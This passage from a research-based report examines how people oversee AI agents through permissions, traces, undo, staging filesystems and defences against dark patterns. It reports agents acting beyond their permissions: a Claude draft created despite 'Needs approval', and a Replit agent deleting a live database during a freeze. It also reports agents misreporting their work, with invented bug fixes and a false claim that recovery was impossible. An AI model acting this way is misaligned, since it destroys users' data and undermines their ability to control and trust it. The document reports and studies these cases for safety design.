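| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail, which needed permission in chat mode |
| Codex | An optional review by a model, off by default | The review applied to every tool in the session or to none |

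In the Claude case, Michael and Roesner had set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. In the web browser's log, the request was labeled as not needing approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A person who picks "Needs approval" expects to be the one who approves, even though Claude's inference may well have been reasonable and a draft does little harm until someone sends it. The only stricter option for anyone who wanted to see every draft first was to block the tool.

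A new Cowork session started without the old permissions, as the app indicated, but when a user returned to an earlier session, its folder access was still in force. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could end that access only through the operating system's own controls, where these existed, or by uninstalling the app.

They reproduced the Claude behaviour at least three times in June and July, and told Anthropic about it on 2 July 2026. Commercial agents change quickly, so these mid-2026 results may not hold for current versions. Users can repeat the tests by setting an action to require approval, requesting something harmless to see whether the agent asks, then withdrawing the permission and checking that the same request fails.

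### Activity traces and editable plans

Many agents display a trace, a running account of their steps with short explanations and sometimes screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well traces help people find mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that browses the web and lets users edit its plan before it starts.

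In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times. Participants noticed three of these estimates, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

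The traces contained a lot of text, and participants found them repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. The traces could also be wrong. In a task to order a pizza, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. People caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. It generally did, because the errors were in how the agent had carried out individual steps.

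The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked a checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when they correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

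With the new display, people found errors faster but were barely more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The study had 12 participants, so these results are tentative. The confidence interval for the time saved includes no saving, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes no effect. The result still matters because a company that measured only speed and satisfaction would conclude that the new display was safer.

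The design is a likely explanation. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly reported a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. A tick on a well-built form means that a program has tested the field, but these ticks showed only what the agent had reported, and participants had no quick way to tell the difference.

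Editable plans let people correct an agent before it starts, and participants used them to add preferences. This works for decisions people can foresee, such as using a museum's official website, but not for problems the agent discovers halfway through, such as a missing youth price. Participants also changed their minds once they saw partial results, and when the agent revised its plan, they wanted to see more clearly what had changed. A plan written in prose also doesn't bind the agent, so a user who has approved "compare prices, then ask me" still depends on the model to ask. CaMeL's programs do bind the agent, because ordinary code carries out the steps.

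### Interfaces built during the task

Another response is to give the user a screen again. Xie and Xie propose that the agent generate a small application for each task, with tables, filters and buttons, and update it as the work proceeds. If the traveller asked about her Lisbon hotels, she could get a panel listing both bookings, with a button beside each. She could pick from visible options instead of writing another message, and still type anything the panel lacked. Companies have begun to standardise the components of these interfaces. With Google's A2UI, for example, the agent describes the components and the user's app draws them with its own buttons and lists, so the agent doesn't have to send code that could do something else. Xie and Xie tried their system on sample tasks but did not compare it with chat or ordinary software in a user study.

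Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, tested a more cautious version with 33 people booking cinema tickets. Their agent adapts an existing screen instead of inventing one. It records what the user asks for, separates firm requirements from preferences, and then filters, sorts or highlights the options. The screen stays in a fixed panel beside the chat, because buttons inside a conversation scroll out of sight as new messages arrive. Final bookings made with this agent left fewer firm requirements unmet than those made with a chat that had the same kinds of buttons but none of these features. People did not finish significantly faster or succeed significantly more often with it.

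A filter also hides results. If the agent misunderstands "near the centre", the traveller sees a list with the best hotel missing and nothing to suggest that it exists. Fixed websites have filters too, but the user sets them herself and can usually see which are on. Lee and colleagues partly address this by listing in the chat each change to the screen.

A fully generated screen has a more basic weakness, because the model may get the contents wrong. Hutchins and his colleagues observed in 1985 that nobody can point at a nonexistent object, but this holds only if the list on the screen comes from the system that stores the objects. A model that writes the list itself could leave out the Station Hotel or give the wrong price for the Harbour, and the panel would look as trustworthy as the travel site's own page. It is safer for the model to choose the layout while ordinary code fills in names,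 dates and prices directly from the site's database.

### Can an agent's display serve as a record?

The same distinction applies to records of what an agent has done. How much a user can rely on a record depends on what produced it.

| What produced the record | What it is good evidence of | What it can leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in a message or summary | How the model described its work | Whether the work happened that way |
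| The harness, in a log of tool calls | Which actions the agent requested and what came back | What a click or command did, and whether the user wanted it |
| The service, such as a shop or mailbox | What the cart or inbox now contains | Why it changed, and on whose instruction |

Model-written accounts are the easiest records to read but the weakest evidence, even when nothing in them is deliberately false. In the pizza task, the cart in the browser was the better record. In the Claude test, the log showed why no prompt had appeared, without relying on Claude's account. Ordinary users rarely see such logs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* notes that people generally can't see which tools an agent calls, and few would open a browser's developer console to look.

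A good display could combine these records by linking each action claimed in the model's readable summary to the logged call and the service's current state. For example, it would show "Added three items" next to a cart containing two. The user would still have to notice the mismatch, unless ordinary code compared the numbers and flagged it.

An agent's promises about its future behaviour need the same scrutiny. After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and told her it had saved a hard rule to its memory, requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. She could check the memory file for the rule. But the rule would work only if the harness loaded it into every later conversation and kept it through every compaction, and if the model followed it. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the instruction was in its latest message.

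A read-only permission, like the search-only token in the shirt example, would have protected Yue more reliably. If the mail service had enforced that limit, no summary could have removed it, and a settings page that listed "read only" would have stayed accurate throughout. She had asked only for suggestions, so read access would have been enough.

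## Can an agent's actions be stopped and undone?

Seeing what an agent does, as Yue did when her agent deleted her email, protects people only if they can stop it in time or undo the damage. Graphical interfaces usually let people do at least one.

### How screens limit damage

In a graphical interface, one click usually has one effect. Someone who starts deleting the wrong emails sees the first one disappear before choosing the second, and can stop there. Longer operations, such as copying a large folder, have a "Cancel" button. A deleted file goes to a recycle bin, and its owner can usually restore it until they empty the bin.

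Many programs also keep an undo history. After the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the program can apply their inverses in the opposite order, from aₙ⁻¹ back to a₁⁻¹. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if doing it and then its inverse leaves everything as it was:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id.

Some designers thought undo should replace confirmation screens. In 2005 David Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, wrote that he had never seen anyone read a confirmation box, realise their error and click "No". Two years later Aza Raskin, in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, argued that people act from habit, so they will always make slips and software should let them undo their actions. Platt exaggerated, since most people turned back at most of the browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt counted. But undo has the advantage of working even for people who weren't paying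 attention when they clicked.

Undo helps only if a person notices the error while it can still be reversed. That period may be months for a file in a recycle bin, but is about two minutes for a message in some chat apps.

### Why agents weaken these limits

People tend to look less often when an agent is doing the work, so they take longer to notice an error. According to Anthropic, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take 9 actions in the median turn, and at least 540 in one of the longest, before its user has to look. An error near the start may affect every later action.

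Agents can also reduce w to zero. The recycle bin belongs to the program that displays files and folders, so an agent that deletes files by typed command usually bypasses it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". In typed commands, "~" also means the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory. A person dragging the file to the bin could not have made this mistake, and could have retrieved the file afterwards.

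Tasks that cross several programs have no shared undo history. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of postponing a briefing by a day. The agent has to change a calendar entry and a team announcement but leave a flight booking alone. If it picks the wrong day, undo in the calendar restores the entry, but the announcement still gives the wrong date. If it also changed the flight, the user has to find that out separately and deal with the airline.

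Some effects cannot be undone at all. A user can send a correction after a message, but the recipient has still read the original. Changing a leaked password stops further use of it but does not recover anything a thief has already copied.

### Stopping an agent partway

A typed "stop" is one more message for the model to interpret, whereas a stop button can make the harness block any further calls. TaskVM, the prototype that Yang and colleagues built for computer-use agents, has a pause control that blocks calls in this way. It also discards any action that the model was already preparing under the old instructions when the user stepped in. To do this, the program numbers the periods between interventions, starting a new one whenever the user revises the task, and carries out an action only if it was proposed in the current period.

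TaskVM stopped where it should in all 36 automated tests. But a pause takes effect between steps and can't take back an action that has already been sent. It also gives little protection when a single step has a large effect. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased an entire drive with one command.

Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise a replayed agent, once through TaskVM and once through a chat. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated their ability to stop and redirect the agent at 5.7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with the chat. Eleven people tried rollback in TaskVM, compared with two in the chat. Yet their corrections produced the right final result equally often, in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface. Because the agent's behaviour was a recording, the study can't show whether TaskVM would prevent more damage in real use.

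The median time to intervene was 85 seconds with TaskVM and 66 with the chat, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Half of Claude Code's turns finish within about 45 seconds. The tasks and products differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests people will often be too late to stop an agent and will have to rely on undo.

### 290 reports of agents and files

Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic study of how coding agents misuse access to files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues (complaints and requests that users file with a software project), and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws.

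The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (someone demonstrated a working attack), and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its labels and refined the definitions.

| What the study examined | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did to the files | Incidents and exploits where this was known | Wrote over or corrupted them 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
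| How the agent reacted | Incidents and exploits where this was known | Carried on unaware 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| Whether the damage was recoverable | Incidents and exploits where this was known | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |
| What contributed | All 290 reports, with overlaps | Harness 218 (75%), model 168 (58%), user 105 (36%) |

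Each of the first three rows therefore covers at most 207 reports, and fewer where details were missing. In 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

In one of the worst losses, an agent destroyed 110 legal documents even though it had made a copy first. Apple's iCloud can keep a file online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. The agent copied these placeholders and then deleted the originals.

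The 11 per cent includes an agent that reported 15 of 15 bugs as fixed after making up data. The researchers describe such agents as lying. A false report doesn't prove intent, but it misleads the user either way. One of the 68 per cent that carried on stated that "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. This larger group is a bigger obstacle to recovery, because an agent that hasn't noticed damage won't try to repair it or tell anyone.

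The model contributed in 168 reports, most often by choosing a wrong action, such as deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. In 28 reports, the user's instruction was lost when the harness summarised the conversation. The harness contributed in 218 reports. In 77 of these, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not its typed commands, so an agent that could not open a file with a built-in tool could open it with a typed command. Users contributed mostly by switching off approval prompts (80 reports), often because of approval fatigue. In another 31 reports, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do.

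These counts do not show that harnesses are more to blame than models. A single mistake can count against both, because the model made it and the harness failed to stop it. The total also includes the 83 weaknesses, for which nobody had shown any harm.

Public reports don't measure how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. People are also more likely to post about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses could be well below 40 per cent. On the other hand, damage that nobody noticed rarely gets reported. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but these counts can't be used to rank the products because they partly reflect how many people use each one and where they complain.

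### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a Replit agent that builds and runs programs from requests in ordinary language. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to a Register report reproduced in the AI Incident Database (*Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze". The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

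The agent described this as a catastrophic failure and told Lemkin, "I destroyed months of work in seconds". It also told him that recovery was impossible. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent said that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin then found that "the rollback did work", and he got the data back. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so it may have taken more than one click.

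The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide had said a rollback would reverse database changes. The old data probably survived because the agent could not reach it. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says it tracks every change and typically keeps the history for up to seven days. In the terms used earlier, w was about a week, but Lemkin nearly missed the chance to restore his data because he believed the agent. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged its answer.

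The freeze had been only an instruction to the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode that changes nothing. Replit now states that its agent cannot modify the live database's data, although structural changes made in development still carry over to it when the user publishes.

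Rollback still has limits that are easy to miss. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that by default a rollback restores the program's files but leaves the database unchanged. The user can tick a box to include the development database, but must restore the live database separately. Someone who rolls back could therefore end up with an earlier version of the program running on data that is still damaged.

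### A filesystem that waits for the user

Lemkin depended on history that a supplier happened to keep. Zhong and colleagues wanted the same protection for every file an agent can change, so they built YoloFS. (Its name comes from "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without approval prompts.) A filesystem is the part of a computer's operating system that stores and retrieves files. YoloFS sits between the agent and the real filesystem, and a session goes like this:

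1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stages any changes, which means that it stores them separately and leaves the real files alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot of the staged state and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list contains something unexpected, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case going back was the mistake.
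4. If a command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS holds it up and asks the user. With no answer, it refuses.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own work.

Let B(p) be the real file at location p and O(p) the staged version, which may be a mark that the file is gone. The agent sees

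V(p) = O(p) if there is a staged version, and B(p) otherwise.

When an agent deletes a file in YoloFS, the file disappears from the agent's view but remains in the underlying filesystem. Discarding the session clears the staged changes, so the agent's view matches the underlying filesystem again. Committing copies the staged changes into the underlying filesystem, after which YoloFS can no longer undo them.

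The fourth step is necessary because staging can't reverse a read. Suppose an agent builds a program with a malicious component that changes the user's settings and tries to read a key that gives access to other computers. YoloFS can stage the changed settings and discard them, but once the component has read the key, it can send the key anywhere. Rules in YoloFS apply to a file's location, so they hold whichever command tries to open the file. This closes the gap between built-in tools and typed commands that appeared in 77 of the reports.

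### Hidden damage and routine work

To test whether agents would use these abilities, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a command to tidy a program's formatting also deleted its documentation. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked in all 11, but the researchers did not count these as successes because its prompts showed only the command, not the damage.

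With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks, without being told to look for it. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One command copied a program to a new location and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal. The real files remained intact because YoloFS had only staged the deletion.

Those three cases depend on a person spotting the problem in the final review, but the study had no human participants. The test projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test, the researchers committed more than 100,000 changed files at once. Nobody would read a list that long, so after a large task, people could approve the final review from habit, as they do with other confirmations. Grouping the list by risk, with deletions and changes outside the project at the top, would probably help.

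The 112 routine tasks each involved one simple operation, such as reading, moving or deleting a file. The test program allowed every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half, but Codex did just as well without it. The figures include only the points where the agent could not continue without the user, so they exclude the final review.

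YoloFS protects only files. Discarding a session doesn't undo an email the agent has sent or a request it has made to a travel site. In the routine tests, the agent also needed no permission to access files inside the project, so protecting a password stored there would require a separate rule.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

To treat reversible and irreversible actions differently, a harness must first classify them. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to classify the actions people take on screens. Its initial scheme had three levels of reversibility: instant, in several steps, and impossible without outside help. In workshops, 12 experts found these levels too simple. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. For others, reversibility depends on the stage, such as whether the shop has already shipped an order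 that a customer wants to cancel. A reversal can also leave traces, such as a notification that someone has already seen.

The team then collected 250 examples of screen actions with real consequences, because existing test sets contained mostly harmless browsing and searching. The language models of the time judged overall impact moderately well but often overestimated it and missed finer distinctions. Today's models would probably do better, but the experts' objections still apply because they concern the actions themselves.

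Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn such distinctions into five classes that a harness can apply before each tool call.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Look up a booking | Go ahead |
| Restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Book a room with free cancellation | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
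| Hard to recover | Change who can open an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Send a password to a stranger | Never do it without the user |

They set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the person or agent must be able to restore it, and no outside party can have seen or acted on the change. If the traveller's agent cancels the Station Hotel booking by mistake, the site's records still show it, so the first condition holds. But she can't restore the booking herself, and the hotel may already have sold the room.

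She might still be able to compensate for the error by booking again. The original booking cost €360, of which the site keeps €180. If the same room now costs €400, the mistake costs her €220 in all. If the hotel is full, she can't get the room back. A compensable tool call could therefore become irreversible within hours.

Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 115 (57 per cent) irreversible. These ratings are uncertain, because when one of the two later reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million sampled tool calls, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the first counts available tools and the second counts actual use, almost half of which was in software engineering.

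Even 0.8 per cent adds up over a long task. If each call independently had that chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would make at least one irreversible call with probability

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Real calls aren't independent, and many irreversible ones are what the user wanted. But a person who lets an agent run for an hour may not be able to undo everything it did.

### When undo causes new damage

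A successful rollback can destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes in all four versions of the test. A procedure that compared the versions and reversed only the agent's edit kept the later work. When the agent and the person had changed the same line, the procedure left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

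Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details the user never sees. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, reopening a closed browser tab restored a half-written message in a plain text box. Safari restored the message only if the page itself had saved it. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a box with formatting controls. A rule that labelled "close tab" as harmless would therefore have been wrong in some of these cases.

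An agent's memory is easier to reverse than its effects on the outside world, because the harness can cut the conversation back to an earlier point. But an agent that no longer has a record of a payment might make it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's conversation and working environment together and gives the agent notes from the failed attempt. Such tools help agents finish long tasks, but they can't reverse a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that reversing outside effects was rarer still.

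### What can be staged

A tool's actions can be undone only if its designers prepare for this in advance. *CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever the reversal will need, the second carries out the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. If the tool deletes a database, for example, the first part copies the database's contents. A saved copy can't undo an external email or payment, so when several agents work together, CoAgent delays these calls until the agents whose work comes first have finished.

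| Action | Can the system hold it for review? | After it has gone through |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete a file | Yes, in a staged copy | Restore a saved version, if later work allows |
| Change a database | Yes, if the agent works on a separate copy | Restore from history, with the same risk to later work |
| Send a message | Yes, as a draft or with a short delay | Send a correction |
| Pay or cancel a booking | The harness can hold the request | Depends on the company, and disputed purchases may take weeks |
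| Read a secret | No, only allow or refuse it | Change the password or key |

Holding a message as a draft works well when sending it is the last step. If the agent needs the reply to continue, such as when it must ask the Harbour Hotel about a late arrival before deciding which booking to keep, the user has to approve the message partway through or let the agent send it unreviewed. But an agent can often put off the irreversible step. If asked to cancel a hotel booking, it could look up both bookings, compare the charges and fill in the form, then leave "Yes, cancel" for the traveller to press.

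## What happens to dark patterns when people use agents instead of screens?

Having the traveller press the final button herself protects her only if the page presents the choice fairly. A travel site that loses its commission when she cancels could show a large blue button labelled "Keep my booking", with "cancel anyway" in small grey type below it. She can still see the hotel, the dates and the charge, and both options work, but the page steers her towards the choice that is better for the company. Designers and regulators call this a dark pattern.

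When an agent books a hotel for a user, dark patterns on the booking page work only if they can steer the agent. The agent could also steer the user, because it chooses which hotels to mention and how to describe them.

### Safeguards turned against people

Harry Brignull, a British interface designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues sorted known examples into five strategies, which *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) lists as nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Most of these strategies use controls that protect people in other contexts.

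| Control | As a safeguard | As a dark pattern | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected option | Gives people who don't read the safest setting | Adds travel insurance unless the customer unticks it | Interface interference |
| Extra step | Leaves time to reconsider a deletion | Puts five pages between a subscriber and cancelling | Obstruction |
| Required field | Gets a decision that the task needs | Demands an account for a single purchase | Forced action |
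| Pop-up message | Warns of a danger | Asks every day for permission to send notifications | Nagging |
| Order summary | Shows the price before the customer commits | Adds a fee that no earlier page mentioned | Sneaking |

Chrome's designers used a bright blue button to lead people away from insecure websites, and a shop can use the same kind of button to sell insurance.

In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used a program to collect text from about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 shopping websites. They found 1,818 instances of dark patterns, on about 11 per cent of the sites. This count was a minimum, because the program analysed only text and missed tricks of colour or layout. They also identified 22 companies that supplied shops with dark patterns as ready-made features. In 2023 the European Commission reported manipulative practices at 148 of the 399 online shops it screened.

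### Agents and their supervisors

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six computer-use agents on 16 dark patterns. Each pattern had its own test website, styled after sites such as Amazon or YouTube, and an ordinary task, such as buying a product or posting a comment. Four agents ran on general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator.

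All six agents avoided false urgency, scarcity claims and attempts to shame the user. Much of this seems to have been luck, because each agent's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the trick in at most six of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o passed over an emotionally worded offer because it was "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". If the shop had listed the manipulative offer first, the agent could have chosen it for the same reason.

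Recognising a trick often made no difference either. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information and left it ticked, one of them reasoning that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 also noticed an extra item in the shopping cart and paid for it. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user whenever protection took an extra step. Operator and Claude Computer Use did better with the pre-ticked box because they stopped to ask.

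The researchers then recruited 22 people, who each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
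| Pre-selected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal details | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

People supervising an agent avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. The percentages come from small groups. For forced registration, they work out to 4 of 10 people avoiding it alone and 3 of 12 avoiding it while supervising, a difference too small to show that supervision made things worse. The improvement on pre-selected settings, from 4 of 12 to 8 of 10, is more convincing.

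Supervisors did better largely because they were cautious. Many stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided the trick without spotting it. But viewers lose nothing by stopping a recording, while someone who wants the product has a reason to let the agent continue. Caution didn't help when the trick looked normal. Several people accepted registration because other websites had always required it.

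People supervising an agent looked at less of the page than when they worked alone, and they reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent alone. Some examined only the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen people had to guess why the agent had made its choice. As with approval prompts for ordinary tasks, supervisors were judging a decision without much of the information behind it.

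Supervisors watched recordings, so they could not correct the agent and carry on. Each pattern also appeared on only one website, so a result may reflect that particular page. Newer models have replaced all the ones in the study.

### Tests of newer models

Larger tests followed within months. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, agents fell for the dark pattern in 60 to 79 per cent of attempts, depending on the agent, and people did in 31 per cent. The agents were able to use the websites, since they completed nearly every task once the researchers removed the dark patterns.

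The comparison is a little unfair to agents, because the researchers tested each generated trick on an agent and used the result to make the trick harder to avoid. But the gap was similar on the copies of real websites, where agents fell for 55 to 71 per cent of the tricks and people fell for 33 per cent.

Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns worked more often on Gemini 2.5 Flash when it could reason for longer. When they raised its reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the share of dark patterns that worked rose from 38 to 71 per cent. In one task, a user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged shoppers to buy model B before it disappeared. With the lower limit, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose a different air fryer. With the higher limit, it also closed the pop-up, but then reasoned that "it could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and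 bought B. The agent also completed more tasks when it reasoned for longer, so some of the increase may come from its getting far enough to reach the dark patterns.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41 per cent of the time on average in its test environment, TrickyArena. *SusBench* (2025) compared five agents with 29 people on 55 real websites, into which the researchers had inserted dark patterns. People and agents fell for much the same ones: pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information. Both mostly resisted more obvious tricks.

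In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) used a tool called WebDecept to test how agents handle tricks in online shops. One trick raised the checkout total to 20 per cent above the correct amount. When given only a general warning about untrustworthy websites, all five agents paid the inflated total every time they reached checkout. GPT-5.1 still paid it every time after the researchers told it exactly how to check the sum.

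This is an odd thing to leave to a language model. Ordinary code in the harness could test whether

total = items + delivery + tax − discounts

and stop the purchase if the two sides differ. Detailed instructions worked better for unwanted items in the cart, which GPT-5.1 went on to buy in 11 per cent of cases instead of all of them. But it then completed only 9 per cent of those shopping tasks, down from 53 per cent, mostly because it stopped instead of removing the item.

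By September 2026, Yang, Cheng and Xie had tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on both TrickyArena and WebDecept (*Before Acting, Change the State*, 2026). Without any defence, the model fell for 29.5 per cent of TrickyArena's single dark patterns. When a page combined several, at least one worked in 54.4 per cent of cases.

| Dark pattern | Cases in which it worked on GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|
| Advertising banner | 0 of 45 |
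| Shaming people who decline | 0 of 6 |
| Pop-up with a misleading button | 2 of 45 |
| Donation added to the cart | 37 of 45 |
| Total raised at checkout | 39 of 45 |
| Unnecessary consent to cookies | 4 of 4 |
| Unnecessary terms on a health site | 6 of 6 |

Some of these counts are tiny, but the pattern fits the earlier studies. Open pressure hardly affected the model. The model mostly failed when the page had changed something that didn't block the task, so pressing the expected button had an extra effect.

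Veer, a defence against dark patterns, corrects the page instead of only blocking the agent. It might do this when a user asks for the date of her last flu shot and the agent is about to accept broad terms on health data to get it.

1. Veer predicts what the agent's next action would do, given everything currently selected on the page.
2. It compares that effect with the user's original request. Text on the website can't widen what she permitted.
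3. It finds that she never agreed to the data terms, and plans the steps needed to decline them.
4. It carries out those steps, checks that the page has changed as expected, and lets the agent continue.

Veer reduced the success rate of single dark patterns from 29.5 to 4.5 per cent. A version that only blocked the harmful action left many tasks unfinished. With that version, the agent completed 50 per cent of tasks safely, compared with 85 per cent with the full version. Veer relies on a language model's judgement, so it offers no guarantee, and it can't correct a change that leaves no visible sign on the page.

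### Permission screens that steer agents

A dark pattern can also lead an agent to grant more access than its task needs. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as using a photo or a file. Each task included a permission screen that offered the minimum access, broader access or none. The researchers kept the instructions and options the same and varied only their presentation.

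| Screen shown to GPT-6 Luna | Tasks completed | Correct permission chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100% | 88% |
| Broad access pre-selected and highlighted | 100% | 40% |
| Minimum access pre-selected | 100% | 100% |

All three screens would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only completed tasks. The last row shows that a default can protect an agent's user as it does people who don't read. It can also be too strict. When the screen pre-selected and highlighted "deny", a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed half of its tasks, compared with 92 per cent on the neutral screen.

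Wang and colleagues also told GPT-6 Luna to work out what access the task required and check its choice against that. When broad access was pre-selected and highlighted, the instruction raised its share of correct choices from 40 to 98 per cent. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same instruction raised the share only from 12 to 26 per cent, so people who run small models on their own computers would need a stronger defence.

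### What makes an interface easy for an agent

Companies now have a reason to redesign their websites for agents, and some features that help agents finish tasks may remove protection for people. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) presents Affora, a set of rules and components for interfaces that people and agents share. Many agents work partly from a page's code, which may not describe everything a person can see. For example, a drop-down list may not exist in the code until someone opens it.

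Gao built the same 60 components, such as sliders and date pickers, in nine ways. A mid-range model succeeded 91 per cent of the time with plain web controls, but between 68 and 87 per cent with eight popular component libraries. It had most trouble with choices that appeared only after a click, controls whose current setting was hard to read, and results that soon vanished. In one series of repairs, describing the controls properly in the code raised success from 43 to 67 per cent, and exposing the choices and current settings as well raised it to 90 per cent. Colours and layout made almost no difference as long as this information remained available.

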